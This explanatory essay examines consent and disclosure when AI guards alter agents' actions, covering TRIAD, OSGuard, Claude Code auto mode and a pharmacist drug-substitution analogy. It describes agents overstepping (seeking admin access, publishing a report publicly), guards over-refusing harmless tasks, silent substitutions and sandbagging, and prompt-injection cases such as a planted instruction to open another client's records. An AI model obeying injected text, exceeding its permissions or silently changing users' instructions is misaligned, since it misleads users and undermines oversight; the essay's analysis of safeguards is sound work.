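# Consent and disclosure when an AI guard changes a user's instruction

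## What it means to change an instruction instead of refusing it

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, files or email. A wrong step can do damage, so companies often add a separate system, called a guard, to check requests or planned actions. The simplest guards only allow or block what they check. Others can also change the request or planned action and let the changed version run.

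Suppose a user tells an agent to delete all backups older than 30 days to free disk space. Because deletion is hard to undo, a guard might refuse the instruction, which means declining to carry it out and leaving the next step to the user. Or the guard might alter the instruction, which means the system carries out something that differs from it in whole or in part, such as moving the old backups to an archive. The user knows after a refusal that the backups are still there, but may well think they are gone after an alteration.

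Computer scientists had a theory of such interventions long before today's agents. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) analyses monitors that watch a program's sequence of actions and transform it when it departs from a security policy. These monitors can stop the program, suppress a dangerous action while the program keeps running, or insert other actions. The paper judges these interventions against the policy. But an agent acts on a person's request, so editing its actions can amount to editing the request. It then also matters whether that person agreed to the edit and whether anyone told them about it.

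### Whose instruction it is

The user is the person who gives the instruction. The operator is the business that deploys the AI system to users and sets some of its rules, for example a bank with a customer chatbot or an employer that gives its staff a coding agent. The developer trains the underlying model. (Usage varies: OpenAI says "developer" for a business that builds on its models, which is an operator in the sense used here.)

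A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the system carries out an instruction, and one conversation can have several. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, operators and users as principals, to be trusted in roughly that order. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking called the "Chain of Command".

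The ranking exists because principals want different things. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, an operator sets up a maths tutor to give a ninth-grade student hints but never the full solution. When the student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints, because the operator's instruction outranks the student's. The student may not know that the operator's instruction exists, since users typically see only part of what the model receives.

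Anthropic also has Claude lean towards the operator when the operator and user genuinely conflict, with exceptions. Claude should not actively harm users for an operator or deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

A guard can serve any of these principals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepts "hooks", small programs that run at set points and can inspect an action before the agent takes it. Users can write hooks to protect themselves. A company's administrator can also install hooks, and users cannot switch those off. So when a guard changes a user's instruction, it may be applying the user's own precaution or an employer's decision to overrule an employee.

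### From allowing to altering

*OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its guard receives the original instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, it does not run, and the guard sends the agent a short written reason. The agent then proposes another action.

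When a guard blocks a step, it gives the reason to the agent and doesn't have to tell the user. The agent then decides what to do next and may continue the task in another form, so a blocked step is not yet a refusal in the sense used here. Some guards build on this process, including the one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which sends an unsafe plan back for revision.

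Seen from the user's side, there are eight things a guard can do. It can allow the action, allow it with a warning, ask first, or refuse. The remaining four are alterations:

- It can remove a part. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) has the example of an agent that may publish an aggregate report but must not release personal identifiers. The agent is about to publish an unredacted draft, and the guard's feedback recommends taking the identifiers out.
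- It can substitute one action for another. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes working code for a hook that catches every file the agent tries to write and sends it to a "sandbox", a separate directory, in place of the location the agent chose.
- It can weaken the work, so that the user gets a poorer or less complete version. Anthropic's word for the deceptive form of this is "sandbagging": handing over lower-quality work while implying that it is the best the model can do.
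- It can pass the request to a different, usually less capable model. This is a fallback.

The table applies all eight to the backups and assumes that nobody sends the user any message beyond the intervention itself.

| Intervention | What happens to the backups | What the user knows | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent deletes them | They are gone | Nothing, unless another copy exists |
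| Warn | A message states that deletion is permanent; the agent goes ahead | They are gone, and for good | Stop the agent, if the warning comes early enough |
| Ask | Nothing yet | A decision is waiting, and what the guard proposes | Approve, insist on deletion, or choose a third course |
| Refuse | They stay where they are | They are still there | Delete them by hand or use another tool |
| Remove a part | The agent deletes only those older than 90 days | Wrongly believes that all are gone | Delete the rest, after noticing them |
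| Substitute | The agent moves them to an archive | Wrongly believes that all are gone | Delete the archive, after finding it |
| Weaken | The agent searches one folder of several | Wrongly believes that the search was complete | Run the task again, given some reason to doubt it |
| Pass to another model | A less capable model does the job, perhaps well | Wrongly believes that the usual model did it | Check the result, or wait for the usual model, given a reason to |

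Archiving a backup instead of deleting it leaves the user more options than obedience would have, because the user can still delete it later, and deletion may be permanent. But the user has no reason to look for the archive, so the extra option is of little use in practice.

A guard can also change an instruction and ask the user about the change. When a Claude Code hook rewrites an action, it can attach the decision "ask", which shows the user the rewritten version first as a proposal, or "allow", which runs it with automatic approval and so can make the substitution silent. If the hook's author attaches neither, the rewrite still applies and then goes through the ordinary permission checks.

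### Consent, disclosure, the record and the veto

"Transparency" and "consent" together cover at least four safeguards, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Companies and critics tend to use each term as if it meant a single thing.

Case consent is agreement to one particular alteration, given before it takes effect. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. In the response that OpenAI approves of, the assistant points out that mistakes could be hard to undo, offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and asks whether that is all right. This is the same change that the guard makes to the backups, except that the assistant asks first.

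Standing consent is agreement given in advance to a described class of alterations. It spares people constant questions, and OpenAI worries that too many confirmations would get users into the habit of approving everything. Its answer is a "scope of autonomy", in which user and assistant settle beforehand which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The assistant has to stay within that scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest. How much such an agreement covers depends on its wording. "You may archive where I say delete" plainly covers the backups, but "Look after my disk" might not, and I expect a user and an operator would read it differently after something had gone wrong.

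General disclosure is a published statement that a user's instructions can be altered. It doesn't require the user's agreement, and the user may never read it. The *Model Spec* is an example, since it is the main way OpenAI makes its rules for models public. Claude Code gives more detail by letting users open a read-only list of the configured hooks and see what each one runs. The list shows only what could happen to an instruction.

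Specific notice means telling the affected person that the guard changed this particular instruction, and how. It can come before, during or after the change, but notice given afterwards does not replace consent. It does not have to include the reason. Anthropic accepts that Claude may withhold its reasons for declining part of a task, but wants Claude to be open about not helping with that part.

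Suppose a user agreed last spring that the guard may archive files instead of deleting them. That is standing consent, but the user still can't tell which of today's deletions were actually carried out. Another user gets a message today saying that the guard archived some backups instead of deleting them. This user knows what happened but never agreed to it.

The law on human agents has long treated these matters separately. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, allows an agent to depart from instructions if the agent may assume that the principal would approve on knowing the facts. Even then, the agent must first give notice and wait for a decision, unless delay is dangerous. Swiss law, in article 397 of the Code of Obligations, enacted by the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911), permits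 a departure only where circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission and the agent may safely assume that the principal would have given it. Neither provision settles what a software guard may do, but a human assistant under either rule would ordinarily have to speak to the owner of the backups before archiving them, since old backups can usually wait a day.

Two further things determine whether the four safeguards are useful. One is the record, a stored entry showing the original instruction, the alteration, the reason and the time. It lets an auditor or the user reconstruct events later, but a record can exist without the user being notified. In Claude Code, for most events, whatever a hook prints goes to a debug log and does not appear in the transcript; a message to the user needs a separate field. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes guards for agents'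 use of tools, the guard returns corrective feedback and the agent tries again. If the retries run out, the guard permanently blocks the action and sends a human an alert with the complete history. The design has no such alert for a successful retry, even though the task may have changed during that retry.

The other is the veto, the principal's power to forbid a change or insist on the original instruction. Claude Code gives users a limited veto. They can disable all their hooks at once, but they cannot disable a single hook while keeping it in the configuration, and the administrator's hooks stay on regardless. A veto also works only if the principal learns of the change in time to object.

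### The backup example in full

Say there are forty old backups of 10 gigabytes each. The guard changes the delete command to a move command, which sends the files to an archive, and the agent reports that it has removed forty old backups.

Whether the agent could have reported more accurately depends on the guard's design. In Anthropic's sandbox example, the result the agent receives includes the new location, so the agent can pass it on. But a hook can also replace a tool's result before the agent receives it. A guard that does this could leave the agent as misinformed as the user, and the agent would then repeat the error in its report.

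The user now believes that 400 gigabytes are free and that the data no longer exists. If the archive is on the same disk, the space is not free. An overnight job that needs 300 gigabytes may then fail, and the user probably won't suspect files they think they deleted. If the archive is on another machine, the space is free, but somebody is paying for storage they did not ask for.

The second belief is false wherever the archive is, and it can do more harm. Suppose the backups hold customer records that a privacy law requires the business to erase. The user mentioned only disk space, so a guard that goes by the stated purpose could reasonably treat archiving the backups on another machine as a safer way to free it. The business writes to a former customer that their records are gone. The letter is untrue, the business is breaking the law, and the records sit in an archive that no one monitors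 because no one knows about it. A short message after the move would have let the user delete the archive the same afternoon. If moving the records was also unlawful, the guard would have needed to ask the user before moving them.

The guard looks much better if a few facts change. In this version, there is no privacy duty, and the user discovers that a fault entered the database five weeks ago and is in every backup made since. The archived copies save the business. The wording of the instruction is the same in both cases, so the guard can't tell them apart from that alone.

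The user may not be the only principal. An employer, for example, may have installed the guard to enforce a rule that staff keep backups for 90 days. In that case someone with authority approved the change, but the employee is still left with a false belief about the data. The objection is likely to be paternalism if the guard acted for the user's own good, and deception if the agent reported a deletion that never took place.

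Every case of this kind raises two questions. The first is who authorised the change, which could be the user on this occasion, the user in advance, the operator, or nobody. The second is who told whom what, and when. Disclosure may come before the change, when the user can still stop it; afterwards, when they can perhaps undo it; or never, with only an entry in a log.

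## Guards that send an agent's plan back for revision

A lawyer asks an agent to review the legal implications of a proposed merger. The agent runs a document-review tool, which returns text containing a planted instruction to open an unrelated client's records. The agent follows the instruction and proposes to open them. A guard that can only allow or block must either let the agent open the records or end the run, which would leave the lawyer without a review.

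The case is one of the test histories in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, where Yuhao Sun and five colleagues present the TRIAD framework. TRIAD also allows plan remediation, in which the guard sends the plan back to the agent with written feedback so that the agent drops the bad part and continues with the rest. This lets the lawyer's review go ahead, but it also means that two pieces of software determine what the lawyer asked for without consulting the lawyer.

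### How TRIAD revises a plan

Before each tool call, the agent writes a sentence or two of reasoning and names the tool it wants to use. Nothing runs yet. The guard, a fine-tuned model called Tri-Guard, reads the proposal together with the history of the task and the list of available tools. It then writes a short analysis, which puts the user's task into one sentence, compares the proposed action with that task and notes any planted instructions. The analysis ends in one of three decisions:

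- "Proceed" lets the tool run.
- "Refuse" ends the task. The agent may not call any more tools and must explain in plain text why it is stopping.
- "Update" returns the analysis to the agent, which must treat it as authoritative and propose something else. The guard checks the new proposal in the same way, and the agent gets up to three attempts at revision.

In the merger case, Tri-Guard chose "update" and gave feedback that the instruction to open client records did not come from the user. The agent then ran a compliance checker instead. When the researchers replaced Tri-Guard with an untrained model, it detected a similar planted instruction in the same task but chose "refuse", and the review ended.

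The researchers trained Tri-Guard to make these distinctions using labelled examples. They collected 5,288 agent tasks, had various models carry them out, and labelled each run by what the agent did and where the harm came from. They labelled a run "refuse" if the user's own goal was harmful, and "update" if the goal was legitimate but the agent had followed a planted instruction. Harmless runs were labelled "proceed", including those in which the agent had ignored the planted text. GPT-5.4 then wrote example answers, and the researchers discarded any whose decision disagreed with the label.

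The "update" label depends on knowing what the user really wanted. The researchers knew this because they had combined the legitimate task and the planted instruction themselves, but a guard in ordinary use doesn't have that knowledge.

### What revision gains and what it costs

The main test used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which pairs 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions to make 2,040 attack cases. In the indirect version, the attacker's instruction is in the output of a tool, as in the merger case. In the direct version, it is in the user's own message. The researchers ran both versions on four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. They counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent used the attacker's tool, even if it backed out later. They counted a harmless task as successful only if the agent completed all of it.

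TRIAD cut average attack success from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised average task success from 28.45% to 68.60% across the four agents and both versions. Other guards also stopped most attacks, but usually by stopping the task as well. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B under indirect attack. TS-Guard is the guard model from ToolSafe, an earlier framework that checks each tool call. It appears both in ToolSafe and in TRIAD's loop.

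| Guard | Attack succeeds | User's task succeeds | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.49% | 1.57% | 0.34% |
| ToolSafe | 10.15% | 15.96% | 51.37% |
| TRIAD with TS-Guard | 4.24% | 0.59% | 94.63% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard's untrained base model | 4.75% | 4.80% | 88.65% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 6.05% | 61.59% | 13.90% |

TS-Guard lets slightly fewer attacks through than Tri-Guard, but almost no user tasks are completed, partly because of how the agent responds to its warnings. TS-Guard was not trained to make the three-way decision, so TRIAD passes its warning to the agent, which chooses whether to refuse or revise. Qwen3-32B nearly always refused, while GPT-5.1, with the same guard, refused in only 5.49% of cases and completed the task in 52.28%.

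Revision also sacrifices some safety. Across all four agents, the untrained base model held attack success to about 5.5%, roughly half of Tri-Guard's rate, but completed only about 26% of tasks. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off. A lawyer with confidential client records might well prefer the more cautious base model, while someone planning a holiday might prefer Tri-Guard. In TRIAD, the guard's training determines the trade-off for both users.

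Tri-Guard returned "update", sending the plan back for revision, in 1,885 of 12,075 checks (15.6%). The share was 22.5% when the planted text was in the user's message and 9.1% when it was in a tool's output. At the overall rate, a system that reported every revision would give the user about two notices during a twelve-step task.

But all 2,040 cases behind that figure contain an attack. For ordinary users, the number of notices depends on how rare attacks are and how often the guard objects to harmless steps. The paper has only indirect evidence about those objections. With the attacks removed, TRIAD's agents completed nearly as many of the 51 tasks as unguarded ones, but that score would not reflect a needless update followed by a successful retry. On the harmless tasks of a second benchmark, AgentHarm, the average refusal rate rose from under 2% without a guard to about 16% with TRIAD.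 So false alarms clearly happen, and some presumably lead to needless revisions.

### Whose words the guard removes

The lawyer in the merger case never asked for the other client's records. Removing the planted instruction leaves exactly the request the lawyer made, so the revision doesn't need the lawyer's consent. It is still worth notifying the lawyer, who would surely want to know that somebody has tampered with a document in the file.

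The source of a text is a good but imperfect clue to what the user wants. People often tell an assistant to follow the instructions in an email or the steps on a web page. They have then authorized the assistant to act on that text, and a guard that removes every instruction from it would be overriding them.

Cases are harder when the suspect words are in the user's own message. In another of TRIAD's test histories, the message contained a request to test the aerodynamics of a new aircraft design in a wind tunnel, followed by one to inspect some payload components for faults. Tri-Guard classified the inspection as unrelated and unauthorised. The agent dropped it and ran a flight simulator.

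The benchmark scores this as a success because the researchers attached the second request themselves and named its tool "PayloadTampering". But a real aerospace engineer could easily want both jobs done. The guard receives a single block of text and has to guess whether the user wrote all of it, pasted in a passage without reading it closely, or wrote none of it. The last can happen when one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the delegating agent's instruction arrives in the position of a user message, so it looks fully authorised even though the user may never have asked for it.

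The revision is as harmless as in the merger case if the guard guesses correctly, but it removes half of the engineer's instruction if the guard is wrong. Tri-Guard did somewhat worse on the direct version of the test, where 13.04% of attacks succeeded, than on the indirect version, where 7.80% did. These figures don't measure how often Tri-Guard would delete a request that the user wanted, which is the mistake that matters most for consent, because in none of the attack cases did the user mean both halves of the message.

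Asking the user would settle it. In the wind-tunnel case, Tri-Guard's feedback mentioned requesting clarification as an option if no suitable tool was available. The agent could not have done so, because its standing instructions include the sentence "You should not ask the user any follow-up questions." That rule is sensible for a benchmark, where no one is there to answer, but it means that TRIAD's results don't show how a guard would perform if it could ask.

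### What the user hears about a revision

TRIAD sends the agent a different template for each kind of intervention. The refusal template instructs the agent to tell the user that it cannot comply and briefly explain why. The update template instructs it to return to the user's original task, discard the faulty reasoning and choose its next tool carefully, but doesn't mention telling the user about the revision. The agent's general instructions call for a final answer when the task is done, and the agent may mention a revision there but isn't required to.

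The sample histories are consistent with this. The two that contain an update end with the last tool's result and a line of scores, and neither includes a message to the user. The agent does note in its working text that it will ignore the planted instruction, so a user who reads that text could learn of it. When the untrained guard refused the same wind-tunnel task, the history ended with a message explaining that the agent would not follow an instruction embedded in the text. That user loses the simulation but learns about the suspect passage, while a user with the better guard gets the simulation and may never learn about the passage.

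Some agents may tell the user anyway. For Gemini 2.5 Pro under indirect attack, the researchers counted 81.25% of cases as completed and 39.23% as refused. These add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of the cases were counted as both. Perhaps Gemini finished the user's task and then declined the planted instruction in its closing message, or the guard refused a further step after the task was done. In either case, the user would have received some explanation.

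Adding a notice would be easy because each update already includes the guard's interpretation of the user's task, the action it flagged and the reason, which is most of what the user would need to be told. TRIAD's checks add about five seconds to an average step, so the time to send one more sentence would hardly matter.

### Holding the agent to the user's own words

Many revisions occur when there is no attacker and the request contains nothing dubious. *OSGuard* tests agents on 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also holds history from other sites. An agent that wipes everything clears the YouTube history but also destroys data the user wanted to keep. A guard that sends this plan back brings the agent closer to the instruction, so the user has no reason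 to object.

Guards that send plans back for revision are difficult to get working. The *OSGuard* loop allows two retries at each point and then ends the run. Without a guard, the agent finished 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guard that had scored best at judging single actions, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and 2 runs were stopped. The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would otherwise have succeeded. A user told that "a guard checks every action" would probably expect better results, so general disclosure can mislead if it omits how well the guard performs.

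### When the guard chooses the action itself

TRIAD and *OSGuard* leave the new plan to the agent. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guard that replaces the agent's action with its own. They borrow the method from control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots, and argue that refusing is not always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, a guard that only blocks its next command causes the crash.

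The method starts from a margin, $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the current situation $s$ is from failure. For a shopping agent it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart, so it turns negative when the cart goes over budget. The guard then estimates

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is what the system knows at the start, $\pi$ is a way of acting from then on, and $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$. In words, the formula takes the best possible way of acting and finds the closest it ever comes to failure. A negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable. The guard makes the same estimate for each action the agent proposes. If the result is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard substitutes the action with the highest value.

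In a driving simulation, this guard steered the vehicle safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs when it had full control, compared with 85.2% for a version with perfect knowledge of the surroundings. As a backup for other driving agents, it brought more of them safely to the goal than a guard that could only stop. The stopping guard had the lowest failure rate, but Pandya and colleagues point out that this was an artefact. The simulation ended whenever that guard intervened, which is not possible with a moving car.

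The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts and a $50 budget. The guard could remove up to five items before checkout and got seven of the eight carts under budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

The case for changing an instruction without the user's consent to that specific change is strongest for the car, because there is no time to ask, nearly every passenger would agree, and nothing is lost by reporting the change afterwards. The shopping cart looks similar mathematically but differs in almost every respect that matters for consent. By setting a budget, the shopper has agreed in advance that some things may have to go, but not which things. The guard's margin counts only dollars, so baby formula and chocolates at the same price are equally good candidates for removal. The short window before checkout is a feature of the simulation, and a real shopper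 could usually answer a question. The shopper also couldn't tell this guard to go three dollars over budget instead, because its developers fix its definition of failure when they train it. The researchers leave adaptation to different people's needs for future work.

They also tried a version that leaves the decision with a person. The guard gives spoken-style advice to a driver, played by another language model, who may ignore it. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a second simulated driver, who would act only on advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guard adapted by stressing the danger and putting its instruction in capitals. The driver could still ignore the advice, but a warning that developers train to get a result may not be the one that informs the driver best.

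### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code used to start in a mode that asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, handles those approvals instead of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) recorded the launch on 24 March 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and has since extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan.

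Anthropic's main reason for making auto mode the default was that people had stopped reading permission prompts. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. To test whether users notice dangerous ones, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they took to be an ordinary coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

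The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and the company was testing its own product, so developers at work may do better than 13.6%. But they would have to do much better before a click on "approve" was good evidence of consent.

Claude Code's classifier skips file reads and most edits inside the project, and reviews nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into an approval. The classifier treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For instance, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,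 Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In one incident inside the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped both, holding the agent to what the user had asked for, as *OSGuard* does. Auto mode therefore treats the user's messages as the measure of what the user wants, whereas TRIAD may treat part of a message as an intrusion.

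Auto mode gives the user far more notice than TRIAD. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, a block triggers a notification and adds the action to a "Recently blocked" list, where the user can approve another try. However, the user gets no matching notice of what the agent does instead. If the classifier blocks a deletion and the agent moves the files somewhere else, as in the backup example, the user can see that the deletion failed but has to read the agent's later steps to find the move. If the classifier's response is unreadable, or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action without a notification or an entry in the list. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt clearly relies on them.

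In Claude Code's auto mode, the user can add to the classifier's blocks or overturn them, within limits. Telling the agent "don't push" makes the classifier block pushes, even ones it would normally allow. That block can lapse if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must hold. To overturn a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent would overwrite. A general "you can force-push" is not enough. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes, and the user must then leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The final decision is still the user's unless an employer has set stricter rules.

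OpenAI's Codex has a comparable automatic setting. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an audit of who can authorise what in agent systems, finds that in this setting a reviewing model called Guardian gives binding approval for actions, and the human user is no longer one of the approvers.

The classifier's weak point is judging what a user has agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the project's history. The sample is small, but a guard must make the same judgements whenever it relies on standing consent, and Anthropic has not found a fix whose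 benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Auto mode also gives a better idea than ASB of how many notices ordinary users would receive. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At the software company Gusto, about one session in ten includes a block. These figures come from programmers at two companies, and other users may differ, but at these rates the usual objection to telling users about each intervention, that they would get too many messages, looks weak.

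When users are asked for permission beforehand, their answers seem to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of requests to approve a whole plan from Claude. Some of that gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with than routine commands. It still suggests that people do read when asked about the overall approach, so a designer who wants real consent to a revision would do better to show the user the changed plan than to add another yes-or-no prompt.

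## When pharmacists may substitute a drug, and whom they must tell

American pharmacists often fill a prescription for a brand-name drug with another company's version without phoning the doctor. With an ordinary generic drug, they rarely have to judge whether the substitute still serves the patient, because regulators have already decided which products count as the same. State legislatures have also decided whose agreement the pharmacist needs. A guard like TRIAD has to work out on the spot whether a changed plan still serves the user.

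Permission to substitute a drug is an exception to a general ban. New York forbids anyone filling a prescription from dispensing "a different article" from the one ordered unless the state's substitution law requires the change (Justia, *Omitting to Label Drugs, or Labeling Them Wrongly*, 2022). Oklahoma bars a pharmacist from substituting a similar drug "without authority of the prescriber or purchaser" (Justia, *2019 Oklahoma Statutes*, 2019).

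The bans used to be much stricter. *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States* describes how the brand-name drug industry campaigned against generic substitution from the late 1940s, with support from the main associations of doctors and pharmacists. The pharmacists' association argued that substitution violated the profession's ethical standards. By 1959, laws in 44 states blocked it. States began to relax these laws in the 1960s and 1970s, when their health budgets were growing. The modern rules therefore exist mainly to save money, whereas a guard changes instructions to prevent harm.

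### One prescription in New York and in Texas

A doctor who prescribes Procardia XL, a brand of extended-release nifedipine, for high blood pressure can forbid substitution when writing the prescription. In New York the doctor writes "dispense as written" or "DAW", as the trade publication Pink Sheet's *New York generic substitution* reported when the law took effect. A New York doctor who phones in a prescription must say whether substitution is allowed, and the pharmacist may not fill the order otherwise. In Texas the doctor writes "brand necessary" or "brand medically necessary" on the form, though the state exempts electronic prescriptions from that wording.

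If the doctor hasn't forbidden a swap, the pharmacist needs to know which products can replace Procardia XL. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list for this purpose, commonly known as the Orange Book. When more than one company sells a drug, each product generally gets a code. A code beginning with A means the FDA considers the product equivalent to others, and one beginning with B means it does not, usually for lack of adequate evidence.

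To be rated A, a product must contain the same amount of the same active ingredient, in the same form and taken by the same route, as the drug it would replace. It must also be bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the ingredient at about the same rate and to about the same extent. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* describes the usual test. Researchers measure each product's peak concentration in the blood and total exposure over time, then calculate the ratio between the two products for each measure. The whole 90% confidence interval for each ratio must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

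The limits apply to the whole interval, so the measured average has to be closer to 1 than the limits are, and a generic that averaged 20% weaker or 25% stronger would fail. A generic with a ratio of 0.95 passes if the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.01, and fails if a smaller or noisier study gives 0.78 to 1.16.

Nifedipine shows why a list is useful. Adalat CC and Procardia XL are both extended-release nifedipine tablets, but the FDA's *Orange Book Preface* says they are not bioequivalent. Anyone comparing only their descriptions would probably think Adalat CC a fair substitute for Procardia XL. Adalat CC and its generics have the code AB1, while Procardia XL and its generics have AB2. The pharmacist can replace Procardia XL with an AB2 product of the same strength, but the list does not support using an AB1 product.

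For products with matching codes, the FDA has the "full expectation" of the same clinical effect and safety when patients use them as labelled. The products can still differ in colour, shape, flavour and preservatives. The agency warns that a new colour or shape can confuse patients, and that a dye or preservative occasionally causes an allergic reaction. It treats the list as advice, and its *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2026), which announced final guidance on the codes in August, again describes them as information for states, prescribers and pharmacists. State law gives pharmacists the power or duty to substitute based on that advice.

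New York requires pharmacists to substitute cheaper equivalents. Under section 6816-a of its Education Law, current as of January 2026 on the legal site FindLaw, a pharmacist "shall substitute a less expensive drug product containing the same active ingredients" if the product has the same form and strength and is on the state's list, and the prescriber has not prohibited the swap. The section doesn't require the pharmacist to ask the patient or to mention the change in conversation.

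Texas requires case consent. Under the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code, Chapter 562. Practice by License Holder*, a pharmacist "may dispense any of the generic equivalents". Before handing one over, the pharmacist or an employee must explain that a cheaper equivalent is available and "ask the patient or the patient's agent to choose".

The Texas Legislature also limits how often pharmacists have to ask. The pharmacist can skip the question on a refill if the same patient has already answered it, or if the doctor reports that the patient has chosen. A mail-order pharmacy can put the choice on its order form if the wording is clear and conspicuous. If the patient leaves that part blank, the law treats the silence as agreement and the pharmacy may send the generic.

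In both states the patient goes home with a label that accurately identifies the drug. New York requires the drug's name, strength and manufacturer unless the prescriber directs otherwise. Texas also requires the words "Substituted for brand prescribed", or the same phrase with the brand's name. A patient who remembers the doctor mentioning Procardia may find a bottle marked "nifedipine". In New York that patient has to know that the two names refer to the same drug, while the Texas label gives specific notice of the change. The federal minimum for pharmacy labels, in the statute published by govinfo, covers such things as the dispenser, the date, the prescriber and the directions, but requires neither the drug's name nor notice of a substitution.

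The pharmacist also records on the prescription form which manufacturer's product the patient received. This puts the doctor's order and the pharmacist's change on one document, so an inspector can compare them years later. Neither state requires the pharmacist to give a reason, which would add little because the law allows the swap only to save the patient money. A Texas pharmacist may choose a generic only if it costs the patient less than the prescribed drug, and may not charge a higher dispensing fee for it.

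### Differences between the states

Sacks, Van de Wiele, Fulchino and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Variation in State Regulation of Generic Drug and Interchangeable Biologic Substitutions*, compared the laws of all fifty states and Washington, DC, as they stood on 1 September 2019. For ordinary drugs they found:

| Rule | Where it applied |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists must substitute, rather than may | 19 states |
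| The patient must consent first | 7 states and Washington, DC |
| The patient must receive notice beyond what is on the packaging | 31 states and Washington, DC |
| The law does not explicitly protect pharmacists from greater liability for substituting | 24 states |

Legislatures were therefore much more willing to require notice than consent. In nineteen states, the packaging was the only notice the law guaranteed, and patients often throw packaging away.

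The liability rule matters because a pharmacist who fears being sued over a generic can dispense the brand instead. In Texas, a pharmacist who substitutes a generic has the same responsibility as if the prescription had named it, and the doctor is not liable for the pharmacist's selection.

A patient who objects to a swap may have less power than the doctor. Song and Barthold (2018), in *The effects of state‐level pharmacist regulations on generic substitution of prescription drugs*, describe both mandatory substitution and presumed consent as defaults that the patient can overrule. New York's section, though, mentions only the prescriber's prohibition. A bill there would have let pharmacists supply the brand instead of a generic at the patient's request and had them record the request (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2019), but it died in committee in 2020.

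Another New York proposal, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the education law* (2025), would require the prescriber or pharmacist to tell patients, both orally and in writing, when they are getting a different generic from the one they had before. It has not become law. The current rules focus on switches from brand to generic, but a switch between generics can be just as confusing, for example when a patient who has taken a small white tablet for years is given a large yellow one.

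In Manitoba, Canada, pharmacists must dispense the generic unless the physician has explicitly forbidden it, according to *The impact of a physician detailing and sampling program for generic atorvastatin*. But *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming* cites a 2010 review in which only seven of 15 European Union countries let pharmacists replace a brand with a generic.

### What asking costs

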